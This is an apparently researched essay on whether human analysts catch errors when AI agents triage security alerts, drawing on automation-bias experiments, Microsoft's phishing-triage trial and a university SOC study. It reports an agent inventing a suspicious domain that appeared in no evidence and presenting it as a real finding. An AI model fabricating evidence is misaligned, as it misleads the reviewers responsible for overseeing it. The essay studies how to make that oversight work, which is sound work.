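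Some analysts do meet all four conditions. Suppose the AI's report mentions a successful login from a country where the company has no staff. The analyst has ten minutes, and the SOC's policy lets her escalate anything she doubts. If she approves the AI's dismissal without reading the report, she deserves blame. If she had only a few seconds, or if the login appeared in a log that neither she nor the AI could see, her signature would look the same, but most of the fault would not be hers.

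An analyst who knowingly signs without checking is a harder case. She has created a misleading record and can fairly be asked to explain it. But if she would have missed the attack even after checking as carefully as time allowed, not checking didn't cause the miss. A manager who knows that the whole shift signs this way is at least as responsible for the misleading record.

### Who else had control

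The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics wanted more than a soldier who presses a button whenever a machine recommends it. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons of the people who design and use it. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises that others may hold them responsible. That person can be anyone involved in designing or using the system, not necessarily the one who makes the final decision.

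CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, also examines how technical design and organisations, as well as users themselves, contribute to people deferring to machines. The table applies the four conditions for fair blame to an analyst and three other parties. The engineer's row assumes a SOC that lets the AI close some alerts by itself.

| | Knowledge | Control | Time to decide | Authority to refuse |
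|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst on shift | The AI's report on this alert | The verdict on one ticket | Whatever the queue leaves | Often unclear |
| Manager who sets the quota | The length of the queue and the number of staff | The quota and which alerts need approval | Weeks | Can narrow or stop the arrangement, within the budget |
| Engineer who sets the closing threshold | How the agent did in the company's own trials | The threshold and the participating rules | Weeks | Can keep a type of alert out |
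| Vendor | How the agent works and how it failed in tests | The model, the prompts and the approval screen | Months | Can decline to offer automatic closing |

The manager, the engineer and the vendor know nothing about the particular alert, but they know, or could find out, how often such alerts are missed, and they can change that. A manager can divide the length of a shift by the quota to work out in advance how long each review will last. It would be fair to blame her for a quota that left nobody enough time to notice a suspicious login, though not for the one missed login itself.

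Sharing responsibility this widely can make it hard to say who is responsible for a failure, and each person involved can point to the others. Elish takes this point from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called it "the problem of many hands". A single signature avoids the problem, but the signer could be the manager who approved the arrangement, as the Splunk executive's proposal in the previous section implies.

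### Signing for other people's work

Defenders of sign-off can reply that many professionals sign for work they didn't do. A senior engineer approves drawings that juniors prepared, and an audit partner signs an opinion on accounts that a team examined. US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even when software does most of the flying.

Elish objects to the pilot's position because software has taken over some of the control while the pilot has kept the responsibility. Holding the engineer and the audit partner responsible is easier to defend because they can usually decide how much of the work to check, send it back, and withhold their signature until they are satisfied. They are also senior to the people whose work they sign for. In a SOC, the most junior staff sign for a system that someone else chose, so the comparison with engineers and auditors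 supports a manager's signature better than a first-tier analyst's.

Elish concedes that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine can't answer to society as a person can, and notes that automation has made flying considerably safer. An arrangement can therefore treat its operators unfairly and still prevent accidents. If analysts do catch attacks, a company could keep the review and address the unfairness separately, for example by promising not to punish analysts for missing attacks they had no time to catch.

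### Whether accountability makes people careful

Another reply is that people take more care over decisions they expect to answer for. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that decision software can weaken its users' sense of responsibility. *Check the box!* describes the same effect in people who share a task with a machine, and compares it to people leaving work to their co-workers. Putting an analyst's name on each decision might counteract this loss of responsibility.

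The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the idea in an experiment published in 2000, using a computer simulation of a pilot's monitoring tasks. An earlier study with the same simulator, which Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*, shows the problem they hoped accountability would reduce. In that study, 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target, reported when they passed points on a map, and watched gauges for dangerous readings. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do.

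Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
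| Correct responses, of all 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved the students' overall scores but made them far worse at the events it missed. They followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, even though they estimated its accuracy at only about 81%, when it was actually 94%. Approving a wrong dismissal is most like following a wrong instruction, since the AI has told the analyst something false and she may have the evidence against it in front of her. The students had an easier job in one respect, because a gauge in the red is harder to misread than a log.

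In the 2000 experiment, participants made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. RAND still presents this accountability as a remedy that works where greater proficiency with AI does not. Wilkins (2019) is more cautious in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a master's thesis that reviews the research. He notes that in earlier studies an experimenter was present as an authority figure, and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. In his own experiment, 40 participants played a computer game, and 20 of them expected to be interviewed afterwards about their decisions. Those 20 played differently from the rest with no authority figure in the room, but he calls the results inconclusive.

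Professionals may respond less than students do. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, ran a similar test on pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Analysts are professionals too, so this result is a reason not to expect much from putting their names on tickets.

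*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a more encouraging experiment, in which 52 students used an automated aid to tell friend from enemy in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but accountability removed the difference. Both aids were wrong often enough that students saw repeated mistakes. An analyst may go weeks without encountering a wrong dismissal, and the experiment can't show whether accountability would keep her alert for that long.

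### What follows for a SOC that scores speed

A SOC that scores analysts on how quickly they close tickets holds them accountable for neither accuracy nor overall performance, the two kinds of accountability that helped in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment. Suppose an analyst approves 600 dismissals a shift and 1 in 10,000 is wrong. She will approve a wrong one about every 17 shifts and will probably never hear about it, while her speed appears on a dashboard every day. Careful checking lowers her score and has no visible benefit for her. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that in such conditions, relying on the machine becomes "socially and cognitively rational", and that people gradually lose the ability to spot its errors.

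Such a SOC may still hold an analyst accountable for accuracy after a breach, when it is too late to improve her decision. A research review that Wilkins cites found that accountability helps most when people know before making a decision that they will have to answer for it. Blame after a breach also depends on luck. If ten analysts approve dismissals equally fast, they all take the same risk, but only the one who happened to receive the ticket about the real attack can be blamed for the breach.

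To measure analysts' accuracy before a breach, a SOC needs some tickets for which it knows the right answer, either because it planted them or because someone reinvestigated them from scratch. Agreement with the AI doesn't measure accuracy, since an analyst who approved everything would get a perfect score. The overturn rate, the share of AI verdicts that an analyst changes, doesn't either, because it rewards reversing correct dismissals. If most analysts miss the planted attacks at 48 seconds a ticket, the quota is more likely to be at fault than the analysts, and only the manager can change the quota.

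## Do reviewers catch attacks the AI has called benign?

Reviewers catch some of these attacks. In a Microsoft experiment, security analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict on an attack reversed it 54% of the time, whereas analysts who judged the same kinds of email without AI recognised 83% of the attacks.

These figures come from Bono's trial of Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, which sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Phishing emails try to trick people into doing things such as giving away a password or opening a harmful file. There is much less evidence for alerts about intrusions.

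### A trial with planted mistakes

Bono randomly assigned 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft to three groups. The 52 in the control group saw emails in random order and had no AI. The 56 in the "Aware" group saw the AI's verdict on each email, could open a file with its reasons, and received the emails it had called malicious before the rest. The 59 in the "Blind" group received their emails in the same order but didn't know that an AI had chosen it.

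Each analyst marked 25 emails as malicious or not malicious and couldn't change an answer later. A folder for each email held its text, a list of its links, screenshots of what the links led to, and harmless copies of any attachments.

The 93 emails were a random sample of those Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create errors. To create ten wrong dismissals, he changed the verdict on malicious emails to "not malicious" and attached the kind of explanation the agent writes for harmless ones. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. He also created five wrong escalations.

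Every queue contained five attacks and 20 harmless emails. The AI had escalated four attacks and one harmless email, and dismissed one attack and 19 harmless emails. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the AI's verdicts of malicious and 95% of its other verdicts were correct. These were the exact rates in their queues.

Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and ranged from $35 for an honest effort to $85 for the top 10% of analysts. Analysts scored four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email, because a missed attack usually costs a company more than a false alarm.

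| The AI's verdict | What the analysts did | Aware group | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct escalation | Recognised the attack | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Wrong escalation | Called the harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Correct dismissal | Recognised the email as harmless | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Wrong dismissal | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

The control group never saw the verdicts in the first column, so its figures show how people judged those emails unaided. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups didn't really differ, and for wrong dismissals it is one in a thousand.

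The planted misses were no harder to recognise than the other attacks, since the control group missed 17% of them and 18% of the rest. The Aware group missed 46% of the planted misses. The AI's verdict is the most likely reason, but the order of the emails may have contributed. For the Aware group, the planted miss was one of the last 20 emails, and the other 19 were harmless, while the control group saw attacks throughout the queue. The Blind group saw emails ordered the same way as the Aware group's but without the AI's verdicts, so its miss rate would separate the two explanations, but Bono doesn't report it.

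### What the AI's verdict changed

Bono concludes that analysts were "not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". The Aware group spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group, and was not significantly more likely to accept a wrong escalation. But it still accepted 54% of them. Each analyst saw only one wrong escalation, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from 13 percentage points fewer acceptances to 25 more.

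Deferring to the AI's dismissals made some sense under the pay scheme. Analysts earned 4 points for correctly answering "malicious", 1 point for correctly answering "not malicious", and nothing for a wrong answer, so "malicious" was the better answer only when the chance that an email was malicious was above 20%. The AI's dismissals were wrong 5% of the time. An analyst who approved all 20 without opening any would have earned 19 of the 23 points available on them and finished sooner than anyone who read them.

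Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, helps to show what the verdict did. It separates sensitivity, how well a person can tell attacks from harmless emails, from the criterion, how much evidence the person wants before calling something an attack. The standard formulas are

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the share of attacks a person recognises, F is the share of harmless emails the person calls malicious, and z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve.

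The control group recognised 83% of the attacks that the AI had wrongly dismissed and called 35% of the correctly dismissed emails malicious, which gives a sensitivity of 1.34 and a criterion of −0.28. For the Aware group, the rates were 54% and 14%, which give a sensitivity of 1.18 and a criterion of 0.49. These estimates are approximate because they treat each group as one person, but they suggest that the Aware analysts could tell attacks from harmless emails almost as well as the control group, and that the main difference was that they wanted more evidence before contradicting a dismissal.

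That caution also had benefits, because the control group raised many false alarms. In a queue like the trial's, where the AI correctly dismisses 760 alerts for every 40 it wrongly dismisses, analysts who saw its verdicts would raise about 160 fewer false alarms and miss about 12 more attacks.

### Does reviewing dismissals add little?

Bono argues for the resolve-benign protocol on the grounds that analysts are likely to agree with the AI's dismissals anyway. His own figures allow a test of that argument. Let r be the agent's recall, a the share of its correct escalations that analysts confirm, and d the catch rate. Then the share of all attacks that the agent and the analysts catch together is

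r × a without review of dismissals, and

r × a + (1 − r) × d with it.

Bono designed the queues to imitate an agent that flags 80% of attacks, which he says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements. If analysts recognize 88% of the attacks the agent flags and 54% of those it calls benign, they and the agent together catch 70% of attacks when analysts review only the flagged alerts, and 81% when they also review the alerts called benign.

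The next table uses the trial's published figures to calculate results for 1,000 emails, 200 of them malicious. Bono didn't run the three arrangements side by side.

| Arrangement | Attacks caught, of 200 | Harmless emails called malicious, of 800 | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 164 | 285 | 38 |
| AI, with analysts reviewing only its escalations | 141 | 22 | 9 |
| AI, with analysts reviewing everything | 162 | 128 | 33 |

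Reviewing the 800 dismissals would take about 25 hours, assuming the times in the trial's table are in minutes. The table labels them as seconds, but that is almost certainly a mistake. For the Aware group, it lists 2.8 for a malicious email, 1.8 for a harmless one and 50.5 for the "full corpus". Five malicious emails at 2.8 and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 add up to 50, so the last figure must be the total for a queue. Nobody could read 25 emails and their attachments in 50 seconds. If 50.5 were instead the number of seconds per email, the review would take 11 hours, but the figures for the two kinds of email would make no sense.

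In those 25 hours, the analysts would catch about 22 of the 40 attacks that the AI had dismissed, or 15% more attacks than they would find by reviewing escalations alone. Bono is right that reviewing dismissals is less productive. Finding an attack among them takes over an hour, compared with about four minutes among the escalations. But at the $60 an hour assumed earlier in the break-even rule, each catch would cost about $70 in wages, which is not a high price. The analysts would also reverse 106 correct dismissals, and somebody would have to deal with those.

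Bono also writes that the productivity gains appear to "imply no protection costs". Assuming the agent catches 80% of attacks, he reports recall of 0.70 under the resolve-benign protocol and 0.79 for the control group. After he adjusts for the analysts' experience, the gap shrinks to 4 percentage points and is not statistically significant (p = 0.497). This result leaves open whether protection fell. Bono suggested 3 points either way as an example of an acceptable difference when he set out his research questions, and his estimate falls outside that range.

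His best-known result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. This figure assumes that the agent never makes mistakes, in which case reviewing its dismissals would be pointless. The agent made no errors on the 93 emails, but only 11 of those were attacks, and an agent that catches 80% of attacks would catch all 11 about 9% of the time. If the agent's precision and recall are both 0.8 and a fifth of the emails are malicious, the gain falls to 3.1 times.

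Better agents leave fewer missed attacks for reviewers to find. If an agent missed as few attacks as AIDA and reviewers caught the same share of them, reviewing its dismissals would catch about 3 more attacks out of 200, instead of 22, for roughly the same number of hours. Tsegai and colleagues still recommend human review for high-impact decisions, but they didn't test any reviewers.

### How far to trust the 54%

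The 54% catch rate comes from 56 analysts who were each given one planted miss, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 41% to 67%. At those rates, reviewers in the calculation above would catch between 16 and 27 of the 40 dismissed attacks.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in the result, since its product already closes the emails it classifies as harmless without showing them to analysts. Bono also excluded 13 people who scored below 40%, although he reports that this didn't change the overall findings.

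The planted misses were probably easier for the analysts to catch than real ones. The agent had recognised each of those emails as an attack before Bono changed the agent's verdict, so the folder contained enough evidence to identify the attack. An attack that fools an AI is likely to be subtler.

Intrusion alerts can also be harder to review than emails. In the trial, everything an analyst needed was in one folder, but an analyst checking an alert about a server may have to search several sets of logs. On the other hand, Bono's analysts were outsiders judging Microsoft's email, and people who know their own company might notice an odd request that an outsider would accept.

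The conditions were also easier than on an ordinary shift. Analysts worked for less than an hour and knew that about one dismissal in 20 was wrong. They earned four times as many points for catching an attack as for clearing a harmless email, whereas a SOC that counts closed tickets gives its analysts less reason to look closely. Like a busy SOC, though, the trial paid people to work quickly.

### The Cloud Security Alliance experiment

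Another randomised experiment, with nearly as many participants, reached a more positive conclusion. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested software from Dropzone AI on 148 people with experience of SOC work or incident response. Each investigated two simulated alerts, one about access to files in cloud storage and one about failed logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords. Half the participants worked manually with ordinary security tools, and the rest had Dropzone's help.

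The people with Dropzone finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. They were also more often right about whether the alert needed further action, but the size of that advantage is unclear because the published figures conflict. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports accuracy of 97% with Dropzone and 68% without it on the first alert, and 85% and 63% on the second, which are gaps of 29 and 22 points. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the same figures for Dropzone's users but 86% and 81% for the manual group, which would cut the gaps to 11 and 4 points. A press release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) puts the improvement at 22% on the first alert and 29% on the second, the reverse of the order in the alliance's article.

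Whichever figures are right, the experiment doesn't show whether analysts catch attacks the AI has wrongly dismissed. Both alerts were escalations, and the study concerned investigations "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding", according to the report as quoted by Virtualization Review. Neither the alliance's press release nor its article mentions Dropzone giving anyone a wrong answer. If it never did, a participant who believed everything the software reported would have scored at least as well as one who checked it. On the second alert, 15% of the participants using Dropzone reached the wrong conclusion, but the published results don't show whether they rejected a right answer or accepted a wrong one.

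The participants' confidence can't show whether they relied on the AI too much, because it evidently had little to do with accuracy. By the alliance's figures, both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, even though the manual group got about a third of its answers wrong. Virtualization Review nevertheless interprets these ratings as a sign that participants didn't over-rely on the software.

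The Cloud Security Alliance also scored each investigation against seven expected steps. Between the first alert and the second, the score fell by 29% in the manual group and by 16% in the group using Dropzone. The alliance attributes the drop to fatigue, but participants investigated only two alerts, and the second may have been harder. The experiment is decent evidence that AI helps people investigate alerts, but it could not measure what happens when the AI is wrong, which is when problems arose in Bono's trial.

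### Automation bias in security work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that it persists with newer AI tools, including those that help doctors diagnose patients. People may overlook signs of an error or think the machine's judgement is better than their own. The size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

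The 2024 scoping review *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* surveyed 48 articles on automation in SOCs and drew up guidelines for designing the tools. It recommends showing analysts how reliable a tool has been over time and, for each recommendation, the confidence level, the reasons and the rejected options.

Bono's trial followed two of these guidelines, since the Aware group knew the agent's track record and could read its reasons. The group still missed 46% of the wrongly dismissed attacks. They might have missed more without this information, but the trial had no suitable comparison group to test that. An accurate track record can also encourage deference, because a reviewer who learns that 95% of dismissals are correct has good reason to approve the next one.

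Showing fewer messages is another way to reduce automation bias. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reports four experiments in which students searched 300 mammograms for cancer, which was present in 30 of them. Software classified the images with 67% accuracy. In two experiments it displayed a message on every image, such as "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent", and in the other two it displayed a message only on images it classified as showing cancer.

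The students relied too much on the software in both conditions, but they missed fewer cancers when it used a definite message and displayed it only on images it flagged as suspicious. The set-up was close to that of a SOC in how often the software's clearances were wrong. Of the 190 images it cleared, 10 contained a cancer, or one in 19, almost the same rate as in Bono's trial.

A SOC could apply this by hiding the AI's verdict from reviewers of dismissed alerts. They might then catch more attacks, but they would probably also raise more false alarms, as Bono's control group did. The mammogram experiments used novices and a task unlike reading logs, so a SOC would need to test the idea before relying on it. According to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), few studies have examined how trust signals change analysts' decisions to escalate.

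### When attacks are rare

People also miss more of what they rarely see, even without an AI to mislead them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and usually study it with visual searches, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, and report whether it is there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the original experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

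*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites studies with even higher miss rates, in which untrained people missed 40% or more of the targets that appeared in a tenth of the images or fewer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and describes it as hard to reduce. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that improved detection was a short burst of images with many targets, after which people learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms.

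*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The AI's dismissals seem to have affected Bono's analysts in much the same way. An analyst reviewing dismissals in a real SOC would face both pressures, because the AI has labelled each alert harmless and she knows that nearly all of them are.

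The rarity of attacks could strongly discourage analysts from reversing the AI's dismissals. In Bono's trial, one in 20 dismissed alerts was a real attack. With a good agent and a low base rate, the figure in a live SOC may be closer to one in 10,000. If analysts reviewed 10,000 such dismissals as Bono's did, reversing 14% of the correct ones and 54% of the wrong ones, they would reopen about 1,400 harmless alerts and have a roughly even chance of catching the single attack. No SOC would accept that workload for long. Analysts would learn to reverse fewer dismissals, and would then miss more attacks unless they also got better at distinguishing wrong dismissals from correct ones.

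Signal detection theory can illustrate how much rarity might matter. Suppose rarity raised the Aware group's criterion from 0.49 to 1.26, the same increase that the AI's verdict apparently caused, and left sensitivity at 1.18. The analysts would wrongly reverse only 3% of correct dismissals, but their catch rate would fall from 54% to 25%. Nobody knows how far the criterion would really move.

The effect may be smaller in a SOC than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, which analysts seldom do. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even respond to rarity by counting more things as targets. But feedback may matter because it teaches people how rare the targets are, and an analyst who sees the AI mark almost every alert benign can learn that without feedback. The experiments also provide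 little evidence about extreme rarity, because most of the low rates they tested were between 2% and 5%. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because weaker results went unpublished.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) found no significant drop in detection when a smaller share of alerts were real attacks. It asked 52 volunteers, many of them students, to judge alerts about logins from two distant cities, using details such as the number of failed logins and the time between the two connections. Half the alerts were real attacks for one group and 14% were for the other. The median participant caught 83% of the attacks in the first group and 86% in the second. The average was lower in the second group (69%, compared with 78% in the first), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.098). With about 25 people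 in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

The volunteers received no feedback on their answers, so the result fits what Caruso and colleagues found. It is still weak evidence about a live queue, because the volunteers had no AI verdict to defer to and attacks in a live queue are at least 70 times rarer than in the experiment's second group, at the base rates used earlier (0.2% and 0.01%). According to the experiment's write-up, a phishing study by Sawyer and Hancock (2018) did find that people became worse at detecting malicious emails as these became rarer, with an effect when 99% of the emails were harmless.

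Nobody appears to have published how often reviewers in a working SOC catch attacks that the AI has wrongly dismissed. Measuring this by observation alone would be slow. If one dismissal in 10,000 is wrong, researchers would have to follow about 500,000 reviews, and reinvestigate the alerts, to find 50 wrong dismissals. Planting known attacks in the queue would be much quicker, but they would have to stay rare, because a burst of them would make the analysts more alert than usual.

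## Can an analyst check how the AI reached its verdict?

An analyst can check part of the AI's reasoning, because many agents record their searches and explain their verdicts in clear prose. Analysts find it much harder to tell whether the agent should have looked elsewhere, and many wrong dismissals happen because the agent failed to do so.

A reviewer might check the evidence the agent retrieved, the reasoning it stated, or the searches it did not make. In the invented alert about a machine account that connected from a home broadband address, the evidence includes the log entry for the connection and the record of who owns the address. She can check both by opening the sources. The reasoning is the argument that these facts point to a harmless test, and she can check it by reading. But if the agent never looked at what the account did on a second cloud service, the report may not mention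 that service at all. To notice the gap, she has to work out what a thorough investigation would include and compare it with the list of searches.

### Fourteen months in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of analysts reviewing an AI's work. During a 14-month study, two doctoral students worked as first-tier analysts in a large university's SOC and built an agent, the Companion, that follows the SOC's procedure. It looks up the outside address in reputation services, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, traces the machine to its owner, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. The agent uses fairly small language models, runs on the SOC's hardware, and can only read data. Analysts can see every search and its raw result.

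Experienced analysts could use the Companion during the last four months. The researchers compared its drafts for 108 tickets with the reports that six analysts filed under their own names. Three of the analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets.

The analysts reused most of the AI's text, with a median "draft reuse" of 96.7% on a measure that counts shared words in any order. A report written from scratch still scored about 50%, because it named the same addresses and machines. The analysts filed 35 drafts almost word for word, used parts of 63 and discarded 10.

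Analysts were less willing to accept the AI's judgement. They kept its verdict on 72 tickets (67%), struck out its recommended action on 34 and deleted its stated uncertainty on 26. They rarely discussed any of this with the AI. On 91 tickets, the analyst sent no message after the request that started the investigation.

The paper's counts imply this breakdown of the verdicts:

| AI's draft verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
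|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts changed 36 verdicts and made 34 of them less severe. They accepted all 38 benign verdicts.

The analysts often had good reason to choose a milder verdict. Of the 26 uncertain drafts they closed as benign, 15 were about Cloudflare tunnels, which make a private computer reachable from the internet. Attackers use these tunnels, but so do students, and the analysts knew that tunnels were ordinary on this network. The agent had no tool for finding this out. However, knowing that most tunnels are harmless doesn't help an analyst recognise a malicious one.

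### Why screenshots changed adoption

The first version of the Companion reported its lookups as text. The text was correct, but the analysts wouldn't rely on it, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. In more than four weeks, they ran only three of the study's tickets through the Companion. The researchers then added software that opened the web page behind each lookup and attached a screenshot to the draft. Use rose from close to zero in the first four weeks to 47.9% of the SOC's tickets in the last four.

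A language model can write that a reputation service flagged an address even if the service didn't, so an analyst has to repeat the lookup to verify the claim. The screenshots came from ordinary software, and the model could not fake them because it could only produce text, so an analyst could quickly confirm a result by looking at one. She could also file the screenshot as evidence, as the analysts already did when they worked by hand. The analysts kept at least some of the AI's screenshots on 95 of the 105 tickets that had them.

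Other research suggests that people check more when checking is easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. But in the university SOC, the researchers also changed the agent's model and instructions during the trial, and the analysts had time to get used to the agent, so the screenshots may not explain the whole rise.

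A screenshot proves that a lookup took place and what it returned, but not that it was the right lookup. For example, a reputation page without warnings looks the same whether the address is harmless or an attacker started using it yesterday.

### The invented domain

On one ticket about a tunnel, the Companion listed as suspicious a web domain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The model had made it up, following the naming pattern described in the alert, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst discovered this only by asking the Companion where the domain had come from.

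The researchers recorded no other invented evidence in the 108 tickets, so the problem seems to have been rare. The analyst's question was also the only request for an explanation in the set. Someone who had only read the draft would have had no reason to ask.

### Vigilance or deference?

Banstola and colleagues conclude that the analysts stayed vigilant, and several of their findings support this. The analysts distrusted the Companion until they could see its sources. They changed a third of its verdicts, added their own screenshots on 51 tickets, and filled in missing details by hand on 12 tickets where its searches had found nothing. They also had time to check, since the three main users typically took between 8 and 21 minutes per ticket.

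The record is less reassuring about alerts the AI dismisses. In all seven outright conflicts, the AI called an alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. One was a clear AI error. The alert linked to a page about known malware as background reading, and the AI reported the malware as though it were on the machine. The researchers regard the other six as judgement calls, and in four of them the firewall had already blocked the traffic. Overruling the AI was reasonable in such cases, but it corrects only false alarms. Sign-off on dismissals depends on analysts catching threats the AI called benign, and they never changed a benign verdict to a more serious one.

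This doesn't mean they missed anything. If 1 benign draft in 100 were wrong, there would be a 68% chance that none of the 38 was. If none was wrong, a careful reviewer and one who approved everything would have left the same record. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets closed as benign, and Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's reasoning influenced the analysts. The analysts' agreement therefore can't show that the AI was right.

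The conditions also favoured careful review. Use was voluntary, so analysts could bring the Companion the tickets they expected it to handle well. Managers gave access only to people with at least six months in the SOC, to reduce the chance of missed errors. The tool had no official approval, and analysts relied on it at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues wonder whether trust would change if management endorsed it. Towards the end of the study, one of the main users told them, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

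### Reading the AI's explanation

An analyst checks the AI's stated reasoning mostly by reading it, and a well-written report can still be wrong. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, studied AI summaries of 50 real incidents at Google with 18 of the company's security analysts. The researchers gave the notes from each finished investigation to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model now several generations old, and asked for a summary of two or three sentences. This should be easier than triage, because the notes contained everything the model needed.

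Analysts compared each AI summary with the one a colleague had written at the time, without being told which was which. In 211 comparisons, they preferred the human summary 61% of the time. They faulted the AI summary for leaving out important details in 35% of comparisons and for factual errors in 42%. They mentioned factual errors in the human summary in only 4%. One AI summary implied that malware had been stopped before it ran, when its first stage had already run. Another didn't mention that there was no sign anyone had used an exposed key.

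These problems were hard to detect from the writing. Analysts called an AI summary hard to read in 2% of comparisons and the more readable of the two in 14%. A plausible explanation can mislead in the same way, as analysts in Bono's trial found when a wrong dismissal came with a rationale written for a harmless email.

Analysts can correct such text if they have something to check it against. In a second experiment, participants edited 75 AI summaries with the incident notes open. Two other analysts compared the edited versions with the original human summaries and preferred the edited ones in 77% of 150 comparisons. The people who wrote the original summaries may have been more rushed than the participants, but the result is good evidence for having a person revise an AI's draft.

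Participants reported correcting at least a few facts in 59% of the AI's drafts, and one called it "mentally taxing" to work out whether the AI had made errors. That participant thought it would be easier for someone who already knew the incident. An analyst who signs off on an AI's investigation usually doesn't know the incident, because the AI investigated it.

Another participant's reason for writing summaries by hand was that it made the analyst step back from the details and verify "that I followed all investigative threads to a reasonable degree". An analyst who approves a finished draft can easily skip this check for missing searches. Kramer and colleagues could not measure the effect of skipping it, since every incident in their study was already closed.

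### What a confidence score adds

Many AI reports also state how confident the AI is. Two recent papers report large benefits from displaying confidence well in a SOC, but only one tested this with people.

Rajhans (2026), who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, recruited 12 analysts and 12 graduate students for *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four displays.

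| What the display showed with the AI's recommendation | Correct judgements | Average time | Reported workload, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| A written rationale of two or three sentences | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| A confidence bar, with a rationale on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

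A bare score gives a reviewer little to examine. When shown only the confidence bar, 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely inspected the details. Novices also tended to accept the written rationales uncritically. People did better when the display showed what would have changed the recommendation, for example that the alert would have mattered less if the address had not been on a list of known threats. Elastic's reports include a sentence on what a malicious version of the activity would look like, which may help for the same reason.

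These results provide little evidence about wrong dismissals, however. No group worked without AI, and the accuracy figures combine missed attacks with false alarms. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were wrong, so participants may have scored higher because they caught more of its errors or because they followed more of its good advice. The study had 24 participants, and Rajhans treats the findings as preliminary.

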